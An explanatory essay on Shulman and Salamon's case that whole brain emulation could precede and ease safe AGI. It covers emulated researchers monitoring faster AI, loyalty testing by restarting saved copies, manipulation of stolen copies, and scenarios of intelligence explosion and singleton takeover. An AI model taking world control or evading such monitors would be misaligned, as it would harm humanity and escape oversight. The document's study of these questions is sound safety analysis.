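# Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon on whole brain emulation as a route to safe AGI

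## What did Shulman and Salamon ask, and where did they set out their answer?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a human brain into software. An emulation, also called an upload, would reproduce a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has yet emulated a human being. Between about 2009 and 2012, Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon worked at the Singularity Institute, a San Francisco organisation that studied the dangers of advanced AI. During that time, they asked whether the world would be safer if emulations arrived before any other kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. They also asked whether, if so, anyone should try to speed up emulation.

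They answered "probably" to the first question and had no confident answer to the second. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk she described as joint work with Shulman, Salamon said that humanity's odds seemed better with emulations, but that she was most uncertain about whether anyone could make them come first. Shulman had separated the two questions in much the same way soon after lecturing in Oxford in January 2010, in an online reply to an essay that urged people to pursue uploading ahead of AI. He wrote that people at the Singularity Institute and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute agreed that developing emulations first would probably mean less existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential). He added that further analysis might overturn this judgment, and that it was much less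 clear whether accelerating emulation was the best use of additional effort.

The answer to the second question does not follow from the answer to the first. In notation that is not theirs, the overall chance of a good outcome is *q*·*p*<sub>E</sub> + (1 − *q*)·*p*<sub>A</sub>, where *q* is the chance that emulations arrive first, *p*<sub>E</sub> is the chance of a good outcome if they do, and *p*<sub>A</sub> is the chance of a good outcome if some other AGI arrives first. Someone can be sure that *p*<sub>E</sub> is larger than *p*<sub>A</sub> and still not know whether to fund a brain-scanning laboratory. The money might not change *q*. It might lower *q*, if the laboratory's results help AI designers more than they help emulators. Or it might bring every kind of AGI forward and so lower both *p*<sub>E</sub> and *p*<sub>A</sub>, because people would have less time to prepare.

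### Emulations, de novo AI and brain-like AI

For the technical side, Salamon referred her audience to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop the Future of Humanity Institute hosted in May 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom describe scanning a particular brain's structure in detail and building a software model so faithful that, when run on suitable hardware, it behaves essentially like the original.

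They distinguish this from simulation. A simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes that produce them, at some chosen level of detail. More exactly, treat a brain as a system whose state *x* changes from moment to moment by a rule *f*, given inputs *I*, and whose outputs *O* depend on its state:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

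A second system, with state *X* and update rule *F*, simulates the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state produce the same outputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the first only if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. A chatbot that had learned to imitate someone's conversation perfectly could therefore simulate that person without emulating them. The strict standard is hard to meet for real brains because a circuit of only three neurons can behave chaotically, in which case a tiny error in the copy's starting state makes it drift away from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the copy's errors should be smaller than the brain's own background noise, so that whatever the copy does is something the original might have done.

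De novo AI is designed from scratch, without copying a brain. Neuromorphic AI, or brain-like AI, borrows working principles from the brain without reproducing any particular person. Suppose a publisher wants software that translates Portuguese novels. It could pay for a scan of a good translator's brain and run the emulation, which would translate as she does, have her memories, and presumably keep her likes and dislikes. It could commission a de novo system, built from whatever mathematics works. Or neuroscientists could work out how the language areas of the cortex learn, and engineers could build a machine that learns on the same principle and train it on novels. That machine's design would come from the brain, but it would not have any particular person's memories or conscience.

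All three might translate equally well, but the publisher would know beforehand roughly what sort of character it was getting only if it chose the emulation. Emulation's appeal as a safety measure starts with this foreknowledge. Salamon called emulations a relatively known quantity, with human values already in them. She then showed a picture of marching soldiers to concede that human values have also led to harm.

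Richard Loosemore did not find the familiarity reassuring. He thought AGI would be safer than uploads, because designers could potentially control what an AGI wants, whereas nobody controls what an unmodified uploaded human wants. Sandberg (2011) answered him in *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, a mailing-list post of 17 June. He reported that most of his and his colleagues' conclusions favoured an upload-driven transition as the more survivable one. He also argued that an AGI is safe only if its motivation falls within a particular subset of all possible motivations, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Loosemore had in mind an AGI whose designers know how to set its goals, and Sandberg doubted that the first designers would know how. If they do, Loosemore has a good case, and much of the reason for wanting emulations first goes away.

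### What it takes to make an emulation

Salamon listed three inputs. Hardware provides the computing power to run the model, and power beyond that minimum would let the emulation think faster than a living person. Brain imaging shows which neurons there are, what shapes they have and where they connect. Computational neuroscience, which builds mathematical and software models of neural systems, lets researchers interpret the images, for example by working out what a synapse does from a picture of it.

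Salamon thought hardware would be hard to influence. Imaging seemed more promising to her because machines can do much of the work, and some efforts to automate it had already succeeded. She thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, and that more research money could make a difference there.

"Interpret" means less here than it may seem to. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that a team could emulate a brain without a theory of how the whole brain works, using a database of low-level facts about its parts and the local rules by which those parts change state from one moment to the next. In principle, the team could produce a working mind without knowing why it was intelligent. In practice, research may not achieve emulation before that understanding. As Salamon told her audience, all three inputs also speed up brain-like AI, and her doubts about trying to make emulation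 come first began with this point.

### Why the order of arrival seemed to matter

The Singularity Institute mainly feared an intelligence explosion, a term from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *The Intelligence Explosion*, Salamon and Bostrom (2011) describe it as a chain of events in which AI of roughly human ability leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than all of biological humanity combined. In her talk, Salamon gave four mechanisms that could make change this fast.

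One mechanism is copying. The first digital intelligence may be very hard to design, but making a second takes only as long as copying a program. If software is the bottleneck, as many people expected, hardware will have accumulated by the time the design succeeds, and the number of such minds could quickly grow from one to billions. Speed-up compounds this, because engineers can move a program that works at human speed onto a faster machine, whereas a person's intelligence cannot leave their brain. Copies of one original could also coordinate more easily than the same number of strangers. The last mechanism is recursive self-improvement. If human researchers can build an AI with research abilities like their own, that AI can use those abilities to improve itself, and may soon move beyond the human range.

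Speed alone would not be a danger, but Salamon also assumed that an intelligence with goals rearranges the world to suit them, and does so more deeply the more intelligent it is. Most rearrangements on that scale would kill us, and possible goals vary far more widely than those of existing animals. She compared designing a powerful AI that would leave human arrangements intact to threading a needle.

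The economist Robin Hanson, a well-informed critic of the argument, tartly summed up the Institute's case in *Shulman On Superorgs* as the belief that someone will soon design an architecture that lets an artificial mind grow quickly from "seriously stupid to super wicked smart". His criticism applies to self-improvement, the most speculative of the four, but not to copying, so a reader who finds runaway self-improvement implausible still has good reason to worry. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cites Hanson's own economic models for the possibility that emulations, which people could copy freely, could double the size of the economy every few weeks.

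Salamon accepted that emulations, being software, could also be copied, sped up and easily coordinated. She thought the brain's resemblance to "spaghetti code", tangled programming that nobody can upgrade one module at a time, would only partly protect against self-improvement, because experimenters could still try variations and copy whichever worked. And if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. For these reasons she treated a world with emulations as unstable and likely to lead to something else, much as she treated business as usual.

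Salamon named four possible end states for history: totalitarianism, human extinction, an uncontrolled intelligence explosion and a controlled one. She asked whether developing whole brain emulation first makes the good outcomes more likely. For the answer to be yes, emulations would have to leave humanity better placed when more advanced AI arrived, but they would not have to stay safe for ever.

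### The documents, 2009 to 2012

Readers have to piece together Shulman and Salamon's position on whole brain emulation as a route to safe AGI from talks, abstracts, online comments and one short paper, because the two never wrote a definitive paper on it. It matters who wrote each source.

People were already discussing the subject before Shulman and Salamon took it up. Participants in the 2007 Oxford workshop had deliberately left social and economic consequences aside, so Sandberg and Bostrom covered little besides feasibility. Shulman had meanwhile contributed two pieces on emulation to the online debate between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues reprint them as "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" and "'Evicting' Brain Emulations".

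The Institute then held its Singularity Summit in New York on 3 and 4 October 2009. After a short introduction, the programme in *Singularity Summit 2009* lists Salamon on shaping the intelligence explosion, then Sandberg on the technical roadmap for emulation and the neuroscientist Randal Koene on why humanity needs it. The magazine Reason reported that Salamon warned that smarter intelligences might get rid of us because our matter is not optimally arranged for their goals. Sandberg had posted an overview of the event by 20 October, when a former fellow student of Salamon's linked to it in the blog post *Singularity Summit 09* (2009). The post mentions the overview's summary of the discussion about two "somewhat competing" routes, emulation and AGI.

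In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon (2011) reports an informal poll at a workshop that accompanied the Summit. The vast majority of participants believed that emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI. She doesn't give a head count or the wording of the question. An organisation that feared AGI ran the event, so some participants may have been expressing fear of the alternative more than confidence in uploads. The poll is decent evidence of what this circle thought in 2009, but very weak evidence that they were right.

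On 27 January 2010 Shulman gave a seminar at the Oxford Martin School titled *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman 2010). The announcement describes him as an independent scholar supported by the Singularity Institute who had previously worked at a hedge fund. Soon afterwards, in his online comment about emulations coming first, he promised to put the talk on the web. The superorganisms paper appeared instead, about groups of copied emulations whose members accept deletion for shared aims. Its abstract follows the seminar's almost sentence by sentence, but he narrowed the claim from intelligent software in general to emulations.

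Shulman is the paper's only author, though he writes "we" throughout, and Salamon is not responsible for its content. Its date is slightly uncertain. Hanson called the paper undated when he reviewed it. The copy now in circulation is a later retypesetting that gives the year as 2010 but cites a web page accessed in April 2012. The paper's substance matches the seminar, so 2010 is a believable date for the substance.

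Salamon's abstract for AGI-11, the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, went online on 3 June 2011. It lists three ways in which emulations might ease the later development of AGI. The transcript of her talk is undated and has a different title, but it is from the talk the abstract describes. AGI-11's *Schedule* (2011) lists her talk on Thursday 4 August under the abstract's title, followed by Shulman's talk on risk-averse preferences and then a panel discussion. In the transcript, she mentions both a next talk and a panel that Shulman will join. MIRI (2014), formerly the Singularity Institute, released the video, slides and transcript under the transcript's title, and identified the talk as one from AGI-11 and as joint work by Salamon and Shulman.

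Another two-day workshop followed the 2011 Summit, and the Institute published a short report on it. According to a passage quoted in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, the group's best guess was that humanity should not accelerate technology related to emulation. The last document is a book chapter called "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", in which emulation is one topic among several. Salamon and Bostrom wrote the extended abstract of January 2011. Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute had replaced Bostrom by the time he announced a version under peer review in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, and a preprint was available by 31 March 2012. Neither version lists Shulman as an author.

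In the discussion of the workshop report, an Institute insider said that researchers at the two institutes and their associates had talked for "thousands upon thousands of hours", but admitted that they had published almost none of the strategy work.

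## How could emulations make it easier to build safe AGI?

Salamon thought a world with emulations would be unstable, so she expected it to end either in AGI or in a permanent halt to research. Competition might also erode the human qualities that made emulations attractive. She pointed to an essay by Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who co-wrote the emulation roadmap, about a future in which engineers can produce job skills without the other parts of a mind that usually come with them. For example, firms running emulated accountants who never missed their children would get more accounts done and tend to outcompete other firms.

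Salamon therefore valued emulation as a platform on which researchers would build more advanced AI. Some of her reasons for thinking this would go better with emulations depend on their being human, and others on their being fast.

### Minds that people already understand

The AGI-11 abstract first considers human psychology. People have long experience of choosing, supervising and paying one another, but nobody can write rules for managing an AI that has not been designed yet. Salamon suggests that a project could use this knowledge of people to select candidates for emulation in advance. The project could also use mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that give self-interested people reason to do what the designer wants. For example, a simple rule might require two emulations to approve every change to an AI's code, and pay each of them for catching an error the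 other had missed.

Salamon warned that an arms race to AGI gives each side a reason to drop safety for speed. Preparing early helps because precautions worked out before the race starts slow the racers much less. People could do more of this work in advance for emulations, because they know roughly what they will be dealing with.

She used a drawing of the Panopticon, a prison where a guard can watch any inmate without being seen, to show how far such arrangements might go. A project might build an organisation more predictable than any of its members by testing emulations repeatedly, restarting them from saved copies and fitting them into narrow roles. She called the scenario dystopian and acknowledged that moral objections might rule it out.

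Bostrom later described a gentler institution in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In it, a group of well-meaning emulations wants to become more intelligent but fears that the enhancement will corrupt its members. The group enhances a few members first, and a panel of unenhanced colleagues studies the result. The others receive the enhancement only if the panel is satisfied, and the group keeps any corrupted members away from important decisions.

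He doubted, however, that the familiarity of human minds would help much. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to his chapter on the subject, lists his reasons. We may know what an emulation can do at first but have little idea how it will respond to changes meant to improve it. Competent engineers might do better with an AI they had designed to be understandable. Salamon had conceded a similar point, saying that once people start editing emulated brains, the brains "can become inhuman fast". Her argument from psychology is therefore strongest for unedited copies of people and weakens once anyone tries to make them smarter.

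Bostrom also thought that an emulation might fail to inherit its original's values. Copying someone's values may take finer detail than copying their ability to do useful work, so developers in a hurry might settle for an emulation that does its job well but lacks the original's scruples. Even a perfect copy could be selfish or cruel, as humans can be. And we haven't seen how even a virtuous person would act with superhuman intelligence and a chance to rule the world.

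Selection could also go wrong, because if the first scans destroy the brain, as seems likely, the volunteers may be unusually willing to take risks. Salamon, however, thought emulations might take fewer risks and a longer view because they could be immortal. She also thought that people who had already lived through one technological upheaval might take the next one more seriously.

None of this makes emulations worse than the alternative. Bostrom accepts that they are at least more likely to have humanlike motives than an AI that might value only paperclips. Salamon's claim was comparative, and a flawed but recognisably human emulation may still be a better starting point than a mind we know nothing about.

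### What changes when researchers think faster

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed could do almost six weeks of thinking in an hour. Salamon's abstract proposes using this speed, and the ease of copying emulations, to monitor later and less humanlike AI. A large team of fast emulations could review everything a fast AI does, rather than the sample a human supervisor can read, and debate the suspicious parts before the AI got much further.

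Bostrom agrees that emulations would find it easier than we would to control an AI, because the difference in ability would be smaller. He doesn't give this much weight, since the remaining difference could be large. More time mainly helps a monitor catch tricks she is capable of understanding. He thinks the advantage would be greater if the emulations were somewhat cleverer than ordinary people or were copies of the most able people.

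Speed would also change how researchers design AI. If an experiment takes a week on the best available computers, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience the wait as about 19 years. It would have a strong reason to work out beforehand what the experiment will show, and very little reason to try ten thousand designs and keep whichever works. Because thinking would be so much faster relative to computing, Salamon expected researchers to rely more on deep theory and less on what she called "brute force". This would help safety if, as Bostrom suspects, methods that need little understanding tend to produce systems that are harder to control.

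She made a related point with Yudkowsky's joke about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", according to which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. It drops because computers improve while their users stay the same. But if chips doubled in speed, emulations running on them would think twice as fast, so each would still have the same amount of computing per subjective hour. Computers would never seem to get faster to them, and they could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with.

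This works only as long as people use better hardware to make emulations think faster. If chips become cheaper instead of faster, a laboratory can buy more of them for each emulated researcher and go back to brute force. A deeper problem is that a good theory of intelligence is useful to anyone who wants to build an intelligent machine, including people who do not care whether it is safe. Faster thinking makes AI designs easier to understand, but someone still has to use that understanding to make them safe.

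### Turning a lead into research time

Salamon gave the example of a project that reaches emulation before its rivals. She noted that the United States built a nuclear bomb four years before the next country did. If the leader in a race for emulation had a similar advantage, and enough hardware to run its emulations at 1,000 times human speed, the emulations would have 4,000 subjective years to design careful safety measures.

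The calculation multiplies the length of the lead by the speed of the emulations:

| Lead over the nearest rival | Subjective time at 100 times human speed | Subjective time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | 400 years | 4,000 years |
| Six months | 50 years | 500 years |
| One month | about 8 years | about 83 years |

At the higher speed, even a one-month lead would give every researcher on the project more working time than a human career before a rival arrived. Bostrom used a larger figure, 100,000 times human speed, which turns a six-month lead into fifty thousand years. The project could also set many copies to work on different parts of the problem. If it used the lead to establish a singleton, his term for a single top-level authority that can prevent threats to its own control, it could give its researchers as much time as they wanted.

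The multiplication is sound, but it depends on several things that may not happen together.

A project's lead in emulation has to be real and has to last. It ends when a rival has emulations of its own, and stealing them may be the quickest way to get them. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) closely link the dangers of emulation to computer security. They judge emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over computing time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal. Assuming that the computers can be secured, they tentatively recommend developing emulation openly, with free software. That may be good advice for other reasons, but it would leave no project with much of a lead, so anyone who accepts both arguments has to choose between openness and a lead.

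Salamon's example works only if the world already has far more computing power than a single emulation requires. Twenty researchers at 1,000 times human speed need roughly as much computing as 20,000 at human speed. If the first emulation needs the world's largest computer just to run at human speed, a four-year lead gives the project only four years of research time. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. But the spare hardware that gives the leading project centuries of research time also makes the arrival of emulations more sudden for everyone else.

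The researchers must also remain sane and loyal. Nobody has worked on one project with the same few colleagues for 83 years, let alone 4,000, and we have no idea what it would do to a person. Restarting the researchers from saved copies would keep them fresh, but they would have to learn their predecessors' discoveries from notes.

Finally, the people in charge have to spend the time on safety rather than on weapons or getting rich. The nuclear precedent is not encouraging, since the United States used part of its four-year monopoly to build more bombs. Bostrom explicitly assumes that the first emulations are "cooperative, safety-focused, and patient", and much of the argument depends on that assumption.

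### Would careless researchers speed up too?

Vladimir Nesov and Wei Dai argued about this in 2012, in the online discussion of the Singularity Institute's workshop report. Both used the Institute's term "Friendly AI" for AI with reliably good goals, and both thought it much harder to build than AGI in general. Nesov agreed that a group that dominated emulation could spend thousands of subjective years on the problem, while researchers without emulation would probably have only 50 to 80. But emulation gives everyone extra time, so Nesov saw no reason why careful researchers would be more likely to finish first, unless they got emulations before all their competitors. That seemed to him about as hard as solving the original problem.

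To illustrate the objection with invented figures, suppose that careless AGI needs 30 years of research and Friendly AI needs 60. If everyone starts running at 1,000 times human speed, the careless project still finishes first, in about 11 days compared with about 22 for the careful one.

Dai replied that the race for emulations would be fairer. Without emulation, the careful side has to solve a much harder problem than its opponents, so it needs a large advantage in people and computers. In a race for emulation, both sides are trying to build the same thing, so a narrow win might be enough. Using the invented figures, the careful project would need a head start of more than 30 years at human speed, but if emulations ran at 1,000 times human speed, it would need to get them only about 11 days before anyone else.

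Nesov still thought the odds were low, because the careful group would need more resources than all the other AI projects, and much might already have gone wrong by the time the race for emulation began. In a related thread, he guessed that humanity had about a 95% chance of never solving Friendly AI if research on it started before emulation, and 97% if it did not. Dai noticed that he and Nesov were both much more pessimistic than the workshop, whose report gave humanity a roughly 14% chance of a "win" if de novo AI came first.

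Dai also replied that the winner of the race might not need to care about Friendly AI at the start. Someone who dominates emulation already has enormous power and no strong reason to build AGI at once, so they could take time to think and might then choose the careful route. I think this supports Salamon's case better than the point about fairness. Nesov answered that the winner might rush ahead anyway out of "natural stupidity", and concluded that researchers should develop enough theory before emulation arrives to make deliberate delay respectable.

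Dai's suggestion also requires a large lead. If a rival is a few weeks behind, the leader has a reason to build AGI at once to avoid being overtaken.

### Two dangerous transitions instead of one

People who favour emulation sometimes hope that it would make the take-off, the climb from roughly human-level machines to vastly more capable ones, slower and easier to manage. Bostrom saw two reasons this might happen, though he considered neither decisive. Emulations would probably use computing power less efficiently than AI, so less of it might be idle when they arrived. They might also surpass us only in speed and numbers, not in the quality of their thought. *Superintelligence 27* gives an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation. A slower take-off would also make it more likely that several powers reached advanced machine intelligence around the same time, and Bostrom doubted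 that this was desirable.

His more serious objection starts from Salamon's own premise that emulation would be temporary. Mature AI would be more powerful and would make emulations obsolete, except as a way of preserving particular people. If emulations come first, the world has to survive their arrival and later the arrival of AI, rather than the single dangerous transition it may face if AI comes first.

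If *r*<sub>1</sub> is the risk of catastrophe in the first transition, and *r*<sub>2</sub> is the risk in the second for a world that has survived the first, the total risk is *r*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>)*r*<sub>2</sub>. The chance of a good outcome with emulations first, *p*<sub>E</sub>, is (1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *r*<sub>2</sub>). Emulation is the better route only if *p*<sub>E</sub> exceeds *p*<sub>A</sub>, the chance of a good outcome if another kind of AGI comes first.

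Bostrom thought that emulations would reduce the risk of the AI transition itself, because the gap in ability would be smaller and there would be more time for research. He thought it very unclear whether this reduction would outweigh the risk of the additional transition. He concluded that the emulation route should look attractive only to someone quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage AI without it.

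By this formula, the case for emulation depends heavily on how pessimistic one is about handling AI without it. Suppose the arrival of emulations carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If humanity has an 80% chance of handling AI unaided, emulation cannot improve the odds, because even a perfectly safe second transition, from emulations to AI, would leave the total at 80%. If the unaided chance is 50%, the second transition must succeed more than 62.5% of the time. At the workshop's 14%, the threshold is 17.5%, so emulations would have to help only slightly. These figures assume that a project aiming at emulation achieves it and does not produce brain-like AI on the way.

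## What would groups of copied emulations do to the risk?

Bostrom's extra transition would have its own dangers, and Shulman's 2010 paper examines one of them. Unlike a human worker, an emulation could hand its job to an identical copy and then be deleted. Shulman expected groups whose members would accept this, which he called superorganisms, to dominate an unregulated economy of emulations. He thought this would make some catastrophes more likely and others less likely.

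### Why accepting deletion pays

Suppose a firm employs an emulated tax lawyer who does far better work when she is rested and interested than when she is tired or bored. The firm could save her state regularly and find the moment when she was at her best. It could then answer each client's question by starting a fresh copy from that moment and deleting the copy afterwards. If a case needs background reading, one copy can do the reading, and the firm can save that copy and use duplicates of it for the rest of the case. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. The method also requires an enormous number of deletions, and a lawyer who cared mainly about her own future would try to escape.

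He expected more from experiments, because their gains accumulate. Trainers could teach a million copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. They could also alter the software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, so the research is practical only if the trainers can delete the failures and reuse their hardware. Some discoveries would work only on the mind that produced them, which would help a group of related copies gain an advantage over its rivals.

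The same methods could produce workers with known loyalties. Copies of one saved state start with the same motives, and an employer could study them with psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. Experience might change a copy's values, but members of a superorganism would agree to deletion before that could happen.

Restoring copies from a saved state stops each one from drifting, but the organisation still has to learn. A guard restored from last month's save may need only a short briefing. A diplomat needs months of memories, so the organisation has to save her again as she learns, and it must test each new save because she is now a slightly different person. If each update carried a 1% chance of an important change that the tests missed, the chance of at least one over 100 updates would be about 63%. The testers have one great advantage, because a restored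 copy remembers no earlier tests and may be unable to tell a staged situation from a real one. Restoring saved states therefore looks like a good way to keep routine workers constant but a much less reliable one for leaders.

### Who would agree to it?

Shulman thought that some people already hold suitable views. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that psychological continuity matters, rather than personal identity itself. Someone who agrees may see deletion followed by a restart from last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Other people might regard deletion as death and accept it anyway. A soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. Even an emulation that cared only about its own successors would have reason to encourage solidarity. If it is about to split in two and cares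 equally about both, it will want them to care equally about each other.

Shulman cited as evidence a 2009 survey of philosophers that included a question about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third thought that the traveller survives. Bourget and Chalmers (2023) give the exact figures in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, along with those from a larger survey in 2020, which also had a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. The table shows the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

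| Question and respondents | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 36.2% | 31.1% |
| Teletransporter, 2020, comparable departments | 36.0% | 34.3% |
| Teletransporter, 2020, all respondents | 35.2% | 40.1% |
| Mind uploading, 2020, all respondents | 27.5% | 54.2% |

Philosophers are much more doubtful about uploading than the figure Shulman had would suggest. Neither question quite fits his case. A teletransported traveller has a successor who remembers everything up to the journey, but the copies that survive a deleted one know nothing of its last hour. Shulman acknowledged this difference, which means that someone could happily be teletransported and still object to deletion.

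But a superorganism does not need most people to agree, because billions of copies could come from one volunteer. People who think uploading would kill them are unlikely to volunteer. Bourget and Chalmers found a strong correlation (0.65) between believing that one survives uploading and believing that one survives teletransportation, so early volunteers would probably be unusually willing to believe that a person survives such changes.

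Employers could narrow the pool of candidates further. According to a critique of Hanson's later work on emulations on the economics site Econlib (2016), employers who copied only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity would presumably choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics content to serve. That makes Shulman's supply of willing candidates fairly plausible. It is less reassuring about their character, because if they would do anything for an employer, how safe they are depends on that employer.

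### How competition would spread them

Suppose a skilled emulation can earn $10 an hour and the hardware to run it costs $1 an hour. Owners will make more copies until competition lowers wages or raises hardware rents enough for the two to meet, say at $2. A new lineage that produces 5% more per hour can then offer $2.10 for the same hardware, which an emulation living on its wages cannot match. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Shulman thought that even a modest advantage could let superorganisms displace emulations who worked for themselves. Emulations with savings or other property could hold out longer.

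Superorganisms would also find it easier to profit from improvements. A firm that trains an exceptional worker loses most of the benefit if she copies herself without limit and drives down her own wage. Patents and copyrights might help, although piracy would be very tempting when labour was software. Members of a superorganism could limit their copying because they would share the aim of funding further research.

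A government could forbid all this within its borders. But if economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms might soon have overwhelming economic and military power. Other countries would have to drop their bans, or risk having the less regulated country disarm them.

Shulman added a military example in which two powers have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. In a society of self-concerned individuals, each citizen faces a 90% chance of death. If death counts as zero and continued peace as one, the attack is worth the gamble only if victory makes a survivor's life more than ten times as good as peace. A superorganism also loses 90% of its running copies, but it starts new ones from saved states as it rebuilds its hardware. Growing back from a tenth takes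 about 3.3 doublings, or less than seven weeks if its economy doubles every two weeks. Shulman compared the loss to the group's everyday deletions and replacements.

This result is frightening because nuclear deterrence depends on each side finding retaliation unbearable. But it assumes that the surviving tenth keeps its saved states and enough industry to rebuild quickly. It also leaves out any biological humans in the attacker's territory, who would have no backups and whose deaths would matter to a superorganism only if its aims included their survival.

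### A world government that is easier to form

Shulman took two dangers from Bostrom's work. An emulation, or a group of them, might take over the world and permanently impose objectionable values. Or nobody might take control, and the competition that also worried Salamon might eventually eliminate even happiness, humour and conscious experience. Shulman concluded that superorganisms increase the first danger and reduce the second, because they make it easier to form a singleton, a single authority that nobody can challenge.

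The increase in risk comes from loyal staff. A government could fill its army, police and civil service with copies of one tested saved state and replace them before their views shifted. It could even assign a copy to watch each of the other residents. That would be enough to stop anyone building weapons of mass destruction and to protect a liberal constitution, but also to keep a totalitarian government in power forever. Existing dictatorships have to worry about disloyal officers and who will succeed the dictator, and using copies could ease both problems.

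Copies could also help hostile powers trust each other. Suppose two states, each run by its own superorganism, want to ban a dangerous technology but will not admit each other's inspectors for fear of spying. Shulman proposed joint teams containing copies from both sides, running inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Each member would examine the same incoming information and have its own way to alert the world to a violation. Their messages would be public and too short to hide codes. Regularly restoring the inspectors to saved states would erase any military secrets they had learned. More superorganisms could join the arrangement until it amounted to a singleton.

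He thought emulations would have good reason to want this. When falling slightly behind means being unable to pay for hardware, competitors have to adopt any change that raises productivity, even one that risks insanity or altered values. Competition could continue in space, where colonists who put nearly all their resources into growth would expand faster than those who used some to live well.

Emulations might not form a singleton until competition had already made their values quite inhuman. Shulman therefore suggested shaping the first emulations to be more benevolent through careful selection, testing and cultivation, so that any later singleton would reflect more of what humans care about. He did not say who should select them. If firms in a hurry do it, they will choose for productivity and obedience, and his advice will have little effect unless someone can make them wait.

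### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepted that emulations who share values can coordinate better, but expected the effect to be modest. Brains are more unified than families, and firms more unified than nations, even though evolution and competition have long favored loyalty. He inferred that shared values become harder to maintain as groups grow, because the parts adapt to local conditions and their values may change too. People can also share values perfectly and still coordinate badly.

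One reader answered that communication is fast and cheap, so the parts of a future power would pool their knowledge, and that a large power can survive a few rebels. A better answer, drawn from Shulman's own proposal, is that no firm or nation has ever been able to restart its staff from a saved copy, so the history of firms and nations is weaker evidence about emulations than Hanson supposed.

Hanson also doubted that anyone could separate a mind's values from the rest of it. Copying a whole mind avoids this problem at first, but it returns when copies learn. If one copy trains as a surgeon and another as an engineer, there may be no way to merge their skills into one mind, or to keep the skills and discard whatever the training did to their values. A group that keeps only a single central version gives up specialists and much innovation. This is Hanson's most damaging point, because superorganisms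 were supposed to win by being more productive. A group could instead keep many specialised versions and test each one, but then it would have to spend resources keeping their values aligned.

He thought extra loyalty might also make human minds less agile, since evolution has already fitted them for close-knit teams. Another reader suggested that a group's members need only agree to put its needs, as its commanders express them, above their own lives. Armies already come fairly close to this. In such a group, the commanders' aims would be the ones that matter.

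Hanson proposed property, contracts and trade instead. Before it was created, a copy could agree to start life with certain resources and to end when it could no longer support itself. Farmers have long lived with a similar threat of starvation. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from other lineages, and applying the same rules among copies of one person would add little cost. Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world in which most emulations are temporary copies that end after a short task. He accepts that copies would be deleted on a vast scale, but does not think this requires devotion to a superorganism.

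Contracts still need enforcement when a copy changes its mind at the end of its hour. Shulman had suggested that superorganisms might themselves be the best police for emulations. In a later addition to his post, Hanson conceded that all the workers in some range of jobs might be copies of one intensely trained emulation and so would coordinate a little better, but he saw no reason for this coordination to extend to a whole civilisation.

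A reader suggested that a monopolies commission could break up any group that grew too large. Shulman replied that a commission able to overcome every local challenge would itself be a singleton. He also said he thought emulation would probably not come first, and that his paper explored what would follow if it did.

Hanson gives good reasons to doubt that market competition alone would produce a world-spanning superorganism. He gives less reason to dismiss the danger of tyranny, because one powerful state with a loyal police force of copied emulations might be enough to impose it.

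### What happens if someone steals a copy?

Loyal copies are only as secure as the computers that run them. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the system can erase or change an emulation, or copy it without detection. A superorganism would be particularly vulnerable because its members are copies of one another. A thief who obtained one saved state could try thousands of lies, threats and bribes on it, restarting it after each failure until something worked. The same approach would probably work on every other copy of that state, including those guarding the army's weapons. The thief could also use Shulman's training experiments to give the stolen copies new loyalties.

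Eckersley and Sandberg's case for openness assumes that computers can resist such attacks, which they see some reason to believe. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, they warn, openness may add to the danger. Shulman's inspection teams depend on the same assumption. Both sides need to read the program that protects the inspectors before they can trust it, but publishing it also lets an attacker search it for flaws. If attackers usually win, neither state can be sure that the other has not corrupted its inspectors, and the treaty loses its means of enforcement.

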